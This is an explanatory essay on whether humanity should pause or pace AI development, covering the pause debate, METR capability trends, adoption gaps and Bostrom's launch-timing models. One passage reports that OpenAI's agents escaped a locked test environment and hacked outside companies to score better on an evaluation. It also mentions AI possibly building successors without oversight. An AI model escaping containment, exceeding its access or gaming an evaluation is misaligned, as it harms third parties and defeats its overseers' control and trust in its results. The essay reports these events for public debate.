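# Should humanity slow or pause AI development, and when is progress fast enough?

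## What the question asks and how it came to be asked

Whether humanity should slow the development of artificial intelligence is a question about timing. Most people who debate it expect AI to eventually match skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, but they disagree about how soon that should happen. Some want it to happen sooner, others want to delay it by years or decades, and a few want it never to happen. The debate began among a small group of researchers who feared that advanced AI could kill everyone. An open letter brought it into the newspapers in March 2023, and in 2026 leaders of the companies that build the most capable systems began to say that they, too, might have to slow down.

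### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. According to the Axios article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans across most economically valuable work, and some of its leaders were already talking of AGI's arrival in September 2026. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is any AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, so a system that automated only scientific research might qualify without being AGI. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones.

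Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard to verify because a system with other goals might behave well while people have power over it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow could count, even if nobody died. Much of the worry about speed is that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and says his company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

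A pause is a temporary halt to building more capable AI, with an end date or a condition for ending it. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow without stopping their growth. A ban has no end date and lifts only if someone meets a stated condition. The practical difference between a pause and a ban is what happens if nobody acts. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed by Robert Wiblin in August 2026, prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas under a moratorium society has to find a compelling case for starting again. In practice, a pause may turn into a ban. Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany, where a temporary moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 led to a permanent exit. Barnett expects that governments would extend an AI pause by default, because he knows of no way for a developer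 to prove a new system safe.

### Three buttons

People often pose the question as a thought experiment, asking whether you would press a button that brought AGI today. But they imagine different buttons, and we can infer little about a person's answer to one from their answer to another.

Pressing one button launches AGI now, and declining means never having it. The choice holds today's safety methods and institutions fixed, so it requires weighing the danger of launching AGI now against everything a world without it would lose, including its chances of survival. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, and a world without AI a more than 50% chance of extinction or social collapse within a century. These figures are guesses, and they aren't directly comparable because a society can recover from collapse. Still, anyone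 who accepted them would have a reason to press the button. The essay's author also thinks that short, carefully tailored pauses could greatly improve the odds that AI goes well while adding little to the other dangers, but the button doesn't allow a pause.

A second version allows for that by offering a choice between AGI now and AGI after a delay whose length the chooser sets. AGI arrives either way, the wait ends on schedule, and no rival builds it in the meantime. The better choice then depends on launch risk, the chance that deploying AGI at a given date ends in catastrophe, and background hazard, the yearly chance of losing what one wants to protect while waiting. To use invented numbers, if launch risk is 20% today and would be 18% in a year, and background hazard is 1%, then pressing now gives an 80% chance of avoiding both dangers. Waiting a year gives 0.99 × 0.82, or about 81%,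 so waiting is better. If the hazard is 3%, waiting gives 79.5%, so pressing now is better. The answer depends heavily on whose hazard is used. The chance that civilization ends next year is presumably much smaller than an 85-year-old's chance of dying, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a timing model on that difference.

The third button slows every developer equally, with full compliance and no change in the order of the race, so the only drawback is that AI's benefits come later too. Many people who worry about AI would press it but oppose any pause that a government could actually enact. They can consistently do both, because a real pause binds only the companies and countries that obey it, and those may well be the careful ones. *Pause For Thought* reports Nora Belrose's argument that illegal labs would appear, the least safety-minded researchers would move to countries outside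 the agreement, and hostility would grow between countries inside and outside it. A pause also creates an overhang, a buildup of chips and methods that allows a sudden jump in AI progress when the pause ends. Even with perfect compliance, the third button wouldn't prevent this jump if it slowed AI developers but not chipmakers.

### When is progress fast enough?

The buttons treat AGI as a single event. "Fast enough" is a question about speed: at what rate of progress does further acceleration cost more than it brings? One can welcome everything AI has done so far and still think that the next increase in speed is a bad buy, because it brings the benefits forward only a little and takes away time in which to test, legislate and adapt. Four tests turn up in the debate:

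- Progress is too fast if safety researchers cannot understand and align one generation of models before the next one arrives.
- Progress is too fast if legislatures, courts, schools and regulators cannot adjust to what AI does before it does something new.
- Progress is fast enough if there is a wide adoption gap, meaning that existing AI can already do far more than society uses it for.
- Progress is too slow if going faster would mean that fewer people die waiting for the cures that more capable AI could find.

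Nothing guarantees that they agree, and the last pulls against the other three.

All four depend on how fast AI is moving. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group mostly pays professionals to attempt the tasks, fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

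A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly a tenfold rise. That would take task length from 27 hours to 270, close to seven working weeks. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already put the newer pace at tenfold a year and predicted that it would probably drop back in 2026 or 2027; the November figures show no such drop yet. At the older rate, a six-month pause would have held back a 1.8-fold increase in task length. At the present rate, it would hold back more than a threefold increase. Slowing development only enough to restore the seven-month doubling would leave AI improving as fast as it did when people first called for a pause.

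METR's time horizons show the speed of AI progress more reliably than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate an eight-hour job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI saw and 41 times what Google saw, and OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more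 slowly between June and October than the trend implies.

If Naam is right, anyone applying the tests about institutions and adoption should discount the tenfold figure heavily, since those tests concern ordinary messy work. The safety test doesn't call for the same discount, because AI research consists largely of the kind of work that METR measures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a separate investigation in which METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. That is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which in turn speeds up the research. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding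 because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

### From an awkward idea to a request from the labs

For years the people most afraid of AI tried to work out how to build a safe one first, rather than trying to slow AI down. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who runs the research project AI Impacts, asked why. She counted three things as slowing down: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, shifting effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. She had collected a long list of reasons people gave for dismissing all of these, including that the reckless would win an arms race, that coordinating the whole world was hopeless, and that safety work was best done just before dangerous AI arrived. She also suspected a more personal motive, the hope that AI would come in time to save one's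 own generation from dying.

Grace replied that restraint is common. Concern over safety or ethics has held back nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering, and in the 1970s researchers in genetic engineering organized a moratorium on their own experiments. By her account, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. These examples show that a technology can be economically valuable without being inevitable. They don't show whether the restraint was wise, and her opponents could cite the vaccine case just as easily. Her first guess on whether to slow AI was "a strong 'probably'", and she mostly wanted people to think before ruling it out. In a later podcast, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she was still asking whether a slowdown should apply to the start of training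 runs or the release of finished models.

Three months after the essay, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the first 1,100 signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The total eventually passed 30,000, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). Within days of the letter's release, the institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that some signatories did not fully agree with it.

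The labs did not pause. By September, when the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute had moved on to calling for regulation (*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, 2023). That same autumn a group of researchers and activists, all of whom thought AI dangerous, held a debate on pausing, and the organizers could not find anyone to defend the letter's request. Most of the participants thought six months was too short, because companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway. Some wanted to save the pause for just before AI became dangerous, some wanted one that lasted until a regulator was in place, some wanted a total stop, and Belrose wanted no pause. David Manheim, who favored pausing until there was a regulator, came away convinced that the vast majority of these differences were about predictions, not values. That may be true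 of the people in that debate, but in the wider dispute people also disagree about how much those alive today should count against those who might live later, which forecasts cannot resolve.

Momentum for slowing AI development grew in 2026. In early June Anthropic asked for a mechanism that would let labs around the world pause together. No other frontier lab had openly requested this, according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on an evaluation. OpenAI halted some of its training, and its chief executive,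 Sam Altman, spoke of a "need" to pace development. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter to the same effect, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued for pacing in his essays. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded, "We can't pause", because China would not.

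In 2023, outsiders had asked the companies to stop voluntarily. Now people inside the companies were telling governments that no lab could risk slowing down alone, which amounted to asking someone to create a way for all the labs to slow down together.

The dispute involves six positions. Some people think progress is already fast enough, because society has yet to absorb the AI it has. Others want AGI soon, because people will otherwise die before its benefits arrive. People focused on the very long term would accept a long wait, since a small reduction in existential risk could outweigh the delay and humanity could use the time to reflect on what it values. Advocates of a stop would prohibit superintelligence until someone has shown it to be safe. Supporters of pacing would let capabilities grow, but slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. Opponents of any deliberate slowdown believe it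 would fail or do more harm than the dangers it is meant to avert.

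## The case that AI progress is already fast enough

This case starts from the adoption gap, the difference between what existing models can do and what people use them for. If that gap is large, much of the benefit AI could bring over the next several years would come from spreading existing models, and less from building better ones. Slowing the development of new models would then give up little in the near term and give people time to adapt.

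A wide adoption gap means we would lose little by slowing down, but even a small loss needs a reason. The case for slowing down therefore also depends on extra time being worth something, either because it would make AI safer or because society would use it to adjust. People who make this argument differ mainly in which of these reasons they give.

### Who makes the argument

Geoffrey Irving wants to slow AI development to allow more time for safety work. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and then cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence. According to Reed (2026), who interviewed him, he expects superintelligence within roughly two to three years. In the interview, which the podcast 80,000 Hours released in August 2026, he said the right time to slow down was now,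 or some time in the past. When Reed asked whether he would accept the damage to an economy that has bet so much on continued AI progress, Irving replied that current models would produce an enormous wave of growth even if all training of new ones stopped.

He called the situation "a massive product overhang", by which he meant the adoption gap, not the overhang of chips that a pause might create. He thinks that after ten years without a new model, people would still be finding better ways to use the old ones. He conceded that stronger models would do more things better, and probably more cheaply. He would still choose to slow down, even though it means giving up those real benefits.

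Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who founded an AI video company, wants faster adoption of AI but slower scaling. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, recorded around mid-2024, he explained why he had called himself an "adoption accelerationist" who would pause the largest training runs. He wanted companies to use their computing power to run existing models for more people and to make them work well in fields such as medicine and law. He thought one more jump in scale would probably be fine, and that a pause might be wise after that.

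The best widely available model at the time was a version of GPT-4. If the world had stopped there, or one generation later, it would not have the coding agents that Irving now offers as his main evidence of unused value. An adoption gap opens whenever AI advances faster than people adopt it, so a gap can't show when progress became fast enough. Determining that requires comparing what would be lost and gained by waiting at a particular time.

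Other writers mostly want time to adapt. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post from August 2026, welcomes the technology but warns that rapid change will strain already fragile social infrastructure. *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (2026) applies the writer Stewart Brand's picture of society as layers that change at different speeds. The fast layers experiment, the slow ones preserve what works, and society stays resilient because each layer responds to its neighbors. By this reasoning, an AI industry that outruns the layers around it loses their support. Even an enthusiast could accept this, and the subtitle of Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) sums up the idea: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US, who want much more than a slowdown, dispute what "progress" means. They argue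 that people expect a technology to become safer, more reliable and more accessible before they expect it to reach the market sooner.

Many people accept the argument's factual premise without accepting its conclusion. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) predicted that the AI deployed by January 2026 would gradually transform the world, as smartphones and the internet did, even if nobody improved it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made a similar claim about work in March 2026, according to gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026). Someone who opposes any slowdown could agree with both claims.

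The two camps may also disagree less about speed than they realize. Mowshowitz remarks in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people who want AI to go "fast" often picture a pace that is extremely fast by historical standards but otherwise not all that fast. If so, some of them might get the progress they want even if the frontier moved more slowly than it does today.

### How wide is the adoption gap?

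Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that near-daily personal use of AI had more than doubled. But people can use AI often for simple tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening is a near-daily user, and as *When will language models be good enough?* points out, a taco recipe doesn't require a model that can solve open problems in mathematics.

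Productivity is a better guide to how deeply people use AI, and the gains there are small. The economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom, but those gains come from building AI and owning shares in it rather than from using it.

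Someone who believes the models are highly capable will read Furman's figures as a measure of how much of their value is still unused. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead takes low use as evidence that the models lack important capabilities. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he dismissed talk of slow diffusion as "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that firms can take on an AI much more easily than a new employee, so they would be using models for employees' work if the models could do it. He also thinks no set of skills that a developer builds in beforehand is enough to automate even one job. If he is right, existing models hold much less unused value than Irving believes, and slowing the frontier would delay most of AI's benefits.

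Models have improved a great deal since Patel wrote that. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, but that forecast about future models doesn't settle whether people underuse the current ones. Naam's comparison gives Patel some support, because even inside OpenAI and Google, where people have ready access to AI, models were handling much shorter tasks than METR's chart implied.

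Irving's own evidence is thin. When Reed asked why the gains weren't showing up in growth statistics, Irving pointed to how useful models already are for programming and business analysis, and to his experience of getting steadily better at using them. Labenz gave a more concrete example, in which OpenAI and the legal startup Harvey had trained GPT-4 further on legal material. As he remembered it, this took perhaps 10% to 20% more computing power, and the result beat the ordinary model in well over 90% of comparisons. Users preferred the newest general version of GPT-4 to the original only about 70% of the time. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different tests, but they suggest that carefully adapting a model to one profession can improve its work there more than a year of general progress does.

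Part of the gap comes from unreliability. *19th December 2024* (2024), an entry in the programmer Simon Willison's link blog, reproduces the argument that an AI may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough for people to stop checking its work, like a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. The fix often depends on the application and differs from what makes a model more capable. This supports the view that progress is already fast enough, although according to the same passage, the newest models at the time also seemed more reliable.

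Habits and incentives explain some of the rest. Mollick told Fortune (2026) that companies that demand, say, a 10% improvement from AI limit themselves to uses that improve an existing process and miss those that would replace it. Labenz's mother gave up after one chatbot failed to help her find a hotel, though Labenz thought other tools could have done it. Productivity figures can also miss improvements in quality. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz reported that running his finished articles past an AI makes them better but slower to produce. Measured in articles per hour, his productivity would appear to fall.

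The gap is probably real, then, but benchmarks exaggerate it, because they measure whether a model can do a task under clean conditions, while a business needs the task done every time. Time and effort can change habits and fix many reliability problems, but they can't supply abilities that the models lack, and Furman's figures don't show how much of the gap comes from missing abilities. Researchers could find out by tracking how people use one unchanged model over several years, but that is hard while companies replace their models every few months.

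### Would AI keep getting cheaper?

Falling prices spread existing abilities to people who could not afford them before. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the decline at about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two.

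The rate of decline varies widely around the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. That is a 750-fold drop, whereas at 13-fold a year the price would have fallen less than 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier estimates, including one that ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the level of performance, and another that finds declines of about 24-fold and 3-fold on two mathematics benchmarks. Epoch's figure is also not the average price of AI, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) notes. A company's bills may rise if it moves to each new model and gives it longer tasks.

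Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that trend continued during a slowdown, nearly everyone would soon have access to AI as capable as today's best.

The trend might not continue, because prices fell while companies were racing to build better models. The 750-fold drop came from OpenAI training a new model that could match o3's score for less, not from o3 itself getting that much cheaper. If all training stopped, as in Irving's example, there would be no more such models, and prices would fall only as chips and the software for running models improved. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing did. If that is a ratio of exponential rates, cheaper computing alone would make AI about 1.5 times cheaper a year, and the $100 job would still cost more than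 $40 after two years.

This is a strong objection to halting all training, but a weaker one to limiting how capable new models may be. Under such a limit, companies could keep training smaller and cheaper models that match today's best. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls several-fold each year, although its estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold and it warns against trusting any one of them. But the research that reduces the computing power needed also makes it easier to build models beyond the limit. Price may not matter much for short tasks anyway. When a question costs four hundredths of a cent, a firm that isn't using AI must have some reason other than price. Price matters more for agents that work for hours.

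### What a two-year delay would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that existing AI would yield a value V each year if society used it fully, and that use rises in equal steps from 10% in the first year to 100% in the tenth. Over the decade it would yield (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0)V, or 5.5V. Suppose a new generation of AI released now would add as much again on the same curve, for a total of 11V. If it came two years late, its use would go through only the first eight steps by the end of the decade, yielding 3.6V instead of 5.5V. The delay would reduce the total by 1.9V, or about 17%.

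Only 0.3V of that loss falls in the first two years, because the new AI would have had few users then anyway. This is what people mean when they say a slower frontier loses little at first. But the loss grows by 0.2V a year for most of the decade, and by the time use of the new AI levels off, it totals 2V, the value of two years of full use.

The example assumes that new AI spreads no faster than existing AI and is worth no more. The table shows what happens when either assumption changes while existing AI stays on its original curve.

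| New AI's yearly value at full use | When it reaches full use | Lost in the first two years | Lost in ten years | Share of ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | Year ten | 0.3V | 1.9V of 11V | 17% |
| V | Year five | 0.6V | 2V of 13.5V | 15% |
| V | At once | 2V | 2V of 15.5V | 13% |
| 5V | Year ten | 1.5V | 9.5V of 33V | 29% |
| 5V | At once | 10V | 10V of 55.5V | 18% |

Faster spread brings the loss forward but hardly changes its ten-year total, which falls as a share of all value because there is more value overall. If new AI reached full use at once, the whole loss of 2V would come in the first two years. So the claim that a delay loses little value in the short term depends on new AI spreading slowly, and the claim that it loses little over the decade depends on new AI being worth not much more than existing AI.

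A delay might also speed up adoption, which would recover some of the loss. Labenz wanted companies to shift computing power from training models to delivering them, and customers who knew that no better model was coming might stop waiting for one. If these changes moved existing AI one year further along its adoption curve, they would add 0.9V over the decade, nearly half of the loss from the delay in the original example.

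All of this concerns a single delay. If the frontier moved at half speed permanently, a model due in two years would arrive in four, and one due in ten years would arrive in twenty. The losses would grow with each generation of models, so an argument for waiting two years does not automatically justify going at half speed forever.

### Benefits that need better AI

Existing models may never provide some of the benefits that people hope for, however widely they spread. The usual example is a cure for ageing. Irving accepts this example and expects an aligned superintelligence to solve ageing, which he regards as a relatively simple problem. If he is right, new AI could be worth far more than five times V, and people would die during each year of delay whom it could have saved. This is the main argument for building AGI soon.

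The usual reply is that medicine moves slowly however good AI gets. A new drug must go through years of human trials and then a regulator's review, and a better model can't make patients respond sooner. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 physical work in scientific research will probably have advanced less than digital work, though it also predicts strong incentives to overcome the bottlenecks.

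This reply is weaker than it seems. Because new drugs must go through trials, a delay would do patients little harm in the next few years, but if AI discovers a drug two years later, patients will generally get it two years later. The delay would be harmless only if existing AI were already proposing more promising drugs than hospitals could test. A better reply is that a slowdown could exempt specialized scientific systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is not a general-purpose model, so a limit on the most capable general models need not apply to its successors.

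A harder problem for the fast-enough view is that AI may become able to deploy itself. Mollick told Fortune that he found it weird that AI companies were building consulting arms to help customers deploy their products. If the models were good enough to destroy all white-collar jobs, he said, they should be able to help with that too. Evidently they can't yet help enough, but a more capable model might, and customers would then get the unused value of older AI as well as the value of the new model. If a new model in the worked example brought both itself and existing AI into full use at once, building better AI would be the quickest way to close the adoption gap, and a two-year delay would lose 3.7V out of 20V, about twice the original loss.

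Some barriers to adoption would remain, since a model can't give itself legal permission to practice medicine or change how a manager's boss measures success. But to the extent that AI could spread itself through the economy within months, people would have almost no time to adjust, which is what many supporters of a slowdown fear. Anthropic's economic scenarios to 2030 illustrate how the economic gains and the disruption rise together. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15% a year, so a delay would be very expensive, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment, so waiting would cost little, but people would also have little to adapt to.

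## The case for AGI soon: the people who die while the world waits

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, most of them from age-related diseases and other medical conditions. If AGI led to cures for those conditions and for ageing itself, it could have saved many of the people who die during a year of delay. Those who want AGI soon weigh these deaths against the chance that AGI kills everyone.

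The journalist Kelsey Piper raised this concern in *The costs of caution* (2023), after someone objected, on behalf of the terminally ill, to a proposed moratorium. The world has tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers, and she thought AI able to do their work might be equivalent to hundreds of millions, each better than the best human. She argued that anyone who thought people might cure cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of a cure within years of such AI arriving. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI progress might have been their best hope. She still wanted development to slow down, because humanity could not recover from the worst outcome. One reader replied that they had thought about the question while their wife was dying and had also favored caution.

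In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models the same concern in several ways, and his results mostly favor speed. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because forgoing superintelligence, unlike refusing to play, does not keep people safe. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, which adds up over time. Surgery concentrates the risk in a single day and offers many healthy years if it works. It might be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but the patient could die in the meantime.

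The models count only what happens to people who exist now, which is called a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations does not count. Bostrom adopts the view to see what follows from it and does not claim that it is correct. He leaves the impersonal calculation, which can justify far longer delays, for later work.

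### Now or never

The simplest model covers the first of the three buttons, which offers a choice between AGI today and no AGI ever. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without AGI, and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. If these rates stay constant, people can expect to live another 1/m₀ years without AGI and 1/m₁ years with it. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. If a launch kills everyone immediately with probability P, it raises expected quality-adjusted life when

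(1 − P) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

which rearranges to

P < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left to live on average, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age. He also assumes that after AGI everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the quality of life stays the same, launching AGI would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If AGI extended the 40 years only to 60, the risk would have to be below 33%, or below 67% if life also became twice as good.

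The 97% figure is about averages. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows P to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. When he posted the paper online for discussion, a commenter pointed out that the same formula would therefore favor a plan certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the surviving 3% could expect to live another 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. The model shows only that life expectancy rises, and it leaves out fairness and people's dislike of risk.

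### How long to wait

In practice people can also launch later, when safety research has made AGI less dangerous. What follows is a simplified version of Bostrom's timing model. It ignores quality of life, holds both death rates constant, and assumes that launch risk P falls at a constant proportional rate r. Delaying a launch by a small fraction of a year, d, changes a person's expected years of life in three ways:

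- The person lives through the delay, which adds d years.
- The launch becomes safer by r × P × d. A successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years, so this adds r × P × d/m₁.
- The person dies during the delay with probability m₀ × d, and so loses the (1 − P)/m₁ years that a launch would have given them on average.

Waiting is worthwhile while the two gains exceed the loss. Dividing by d, multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in P turns this condition into

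P > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

So the best policy is to wait until launch risk falls to the level on the right, or to launch at once if it is already lower. Because the rule sets a level of risk rather than a date, applying it again a year later gives a wait one year shorter, provided safety work has kept pace.

With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch depends on how fast the risk falls. If it falls at 10% a year, launching becomes the best choice once the risk reaches 19%, which takes about 9.5 years. If it falls at 50% a year, the threshold is below 5%, but the risk reaches it in only 4.8 years. If it falls at 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, which is above the starting risk, so the best choice is to launch immediately.

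The longest waits are justified when progress in reducing the risk is moderate. Fast progress soon removes most of the danger, but if progress is slow, a year of waiting removes hardly any, and the person waiting has a 2.5% chance of dying that year. With a starting risk of 50%, the justified wait peaks at 9.6 years, when risk falls by about 8% a year.

Bostrom's own results differ slightly because he defines the rate as the share of risk that a full year of work removes. A continuous rate of 50% removes only 39% in a year, because it applies to the remaining risk, which shrinks throughout the year. Removing half in a year takes a continuous rate of 69%, which shortens the wait from 4.8 years to 3.9. At 10% the two definitions are almost equivalent, and the wait is 9.4 years. The table shows some of his results.

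| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right cell, but the same commenter reran the model and found it should be about 31.4, and the formula gives the same result.

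These waits end while AGI is still very dangerous. AGI launches with a 19% chance of killing everyone in the 9.4-year case, and with a 50% chance in the case of 1% progress from the same start.

The model's death rate is also too high. At 1 in 40 a year, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the real number. The real rate is lower because most deaths come late in life, so someone with 40 years left on average is very unlikely to die next year. The harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, and 62 million deaths a year is about 0.75% of the world's population. With 0.75% in place of 2.5%, the rule for 10% progress is to wait until risk falls to about 6% instead of 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes about 20 years, or somewhat less because the people alive today will die faster as they age. At the lower death rate, even progress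 of 1% a year justifies some delay. The 97% limit for the now-or-never choice doesn't change, since it depends on how many years people have left, not on when they die.

### Impatience, quality, risk and the worst-off

Bostrom then relaxes the simple model's assumptions about what people value. Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and an ordinary 40 years is worth about 18. The limit for the now-or-never choice then falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting future years also lengthens the wait. At a starting risk of 50%, it rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, and from zero to 29 years if it removes 1%.

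A better life after AGI, by contrast, favors launching sooner. If it is twice as good as life today, the 11.3 years fall to 6.7, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. This effect has a limit, because once life after AGI is good enough, all that matters is the chance of living to see it, and waiting can raise that chance. With 10% progress and 3% discounting, waiting is best whenever launch risk is above about 34%, no matter how good life after AGI would be. When that life would be much better than life today, discounting favors an earlier launch instead of a later one, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

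Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this with an estimate from health economics that the value of a life grows as its length to the power of 0.74, so doubling its length multiplies its value by only 1.67. This lengthens the wait in the example with doubled quality from 6.7 years to 8.4. The estimate implies only a mild dislike of risk. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life and a 40% chance of immediate death, which many people would surely refuse.

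The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old and the sick may not live through a delay, and people whose lives are bad now have less to lose. Bostrom therefore argues that a society which gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch sooner than one that weighs everyone equally. That conclusion depends on how the worst-off are defined. Giving priority to those with the fewest years left favors the old and an earlier date, while giving it to those who have lived the fewest years so far favors the young and a later one. Bostrom rejects the second measure. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment, and there is only one dose, he doesn't think the child has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less so far.

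People also care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the models assume that AGI is ready to launch and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more elaborate model has a first phase before AGI exists and a second phase in which it exists but developers hold it back from wide use. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers can finally study the real system and use it to help them. He divides that phase into four parts:

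- In phase 2a, which lasts about four months, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year.
- In phase 2b, which lasts a year, the rate is 25%.
- In phase 2c, which lasts five years, it is 5% or 10%, about the same as before AGI.
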